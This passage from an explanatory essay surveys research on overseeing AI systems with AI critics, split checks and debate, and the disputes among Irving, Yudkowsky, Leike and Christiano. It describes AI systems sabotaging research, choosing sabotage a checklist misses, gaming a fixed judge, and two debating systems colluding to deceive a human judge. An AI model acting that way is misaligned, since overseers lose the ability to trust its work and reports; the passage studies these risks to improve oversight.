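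Splitting works better when each part can be judged without knowing the rest. Yang and colleagues reduced AI judges' preference for their own answers by asking for separate verdicts on accuracy, clarity and other criteria. Yudelson and colleagues tried something similar to detect sabotaged research, with many AI agents each looking for one specific kind of sabotage. They measured how often a judge would find a randomly chosen sabotaged project more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. The agents beat a lone judge by about nine percentage points, though this too could be noise.

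A list of specific checks also covers only the kinds of sabotage someone has thought of. An AI system that knew the list could choose a different kind.

### Who judges the assistant?

All these methods require the judge to trust an assistant. If people can't tell which of two research papers is better and rely on a critic, training the critic becomes as important as training the system that wrote the papers. The critic's training also needs a judge, and the people who couldn't assess the papers may not be able to assess the critic either.

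Leike answers that the assistant's work should be easier to assess than the original work. Finding a bug in a large program may take days, but checking a reported bug may take minutes. If that is still too hard, a second assistant can help assess the first. Leike and colleagues made a similar proposal in their 2018 paper on reward modelling. For example, someone training a system to write novels could use separate assistants to summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess how the characters develop.

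This works only if each task is easier to judge than the one before and the chain ends with something people can judge well. A judge can check a bug that a critic reports, but when the critic finds nothing wrong, the judge can't tell whether the program is sound or the critic missed something. Developers can measure how often a critic misses flaws by planting some, as McAleese and colleagues did, but only for the kinds of flaws they know how to plant.

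The assistant may also share the mistaken beliefs of the system it is checking, particularly if one is a copy of the other.

### Can assisted judges keep pace?

Researchers disagree about whether any of this could work for AI systems far more capable than people. In August 2026, Irving publicly debated the question with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades. *Transcript*, posted by LessWrong user gustaf (2026), records the event. Yudkowsky said he expects that neither today's human institutions nor any much like them could align such systems. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

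Yudkowsky gave several reasons for his pessimism in an earlier essay, *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that a system trained on human verdicts will learn the judges' systematic errors. He also argued that people can't check a much more capable system's plan just by reading it, because they can't foresee all of the plan's effects. And he doubted that developers can rely on setting AI systems against each other, because two very capable systems might find that they do better by cooperating than by exposing each other's lies to a human judge.

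Debate training rewards one system only at the other's expense, which is meant to keep the two from cooperating to deceive the judge. But this opposition applies only to the training rewards. If the systems have developed goals outside the debate, deceiving the judge may serve them both.

Irving shares many of these worries. He told 80,000 Hours that "none of the methods people are applying definitely work at scale", and that leading companies should already be slowing down. He compares a fixed judge to a fixed opponent in the board game Go. A system trained only to beat a weak player learns tricks that work on that player, then loses badly to a strong one. Similarly, a system trained against a fixed judge learns tricks that work on that judge.

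Irving is nevertheless more hopeful because he thinks researchers can study these failures before such systems exist. They can describe a very capable system mathematically and test whether a method of oversight would work on it, or design small experiments that reproduce a specific problem. Obfuscated arguments, for example, turned up in debates between people. His new organisation, Resolution, also plans to use AI systems to speed up this work. Much of it is proofs, which a program can check without human judgement.

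However, a proof about a mathematical model is useful only if real systems resemble the model. Someone still has to judge whether they do, because a proof checker can't. Irving also says that a system that behaves well enough when it reaches human ability might help keep its successors behaving well, but he does not claim to know that it would.

Leike makes a different argument for optimism. If noticing bad behaviour is easier than carrying it out unnoticed, a monitor that uses its full ability should catch a system of about the same size. The sabotaged research is a reason to doubt that premise, since people struggle to detect sabotage even when they have all the code.

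Christiano, who helped develop both comparison feedback and debate, is also uncertain. In a November 2026 interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he says that better ways of grading AI systems' work will help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping much more capable systems under control. He hopes that AI systems will work out a solution as they improve. If they do, people would have to judge whether that solution is any good.
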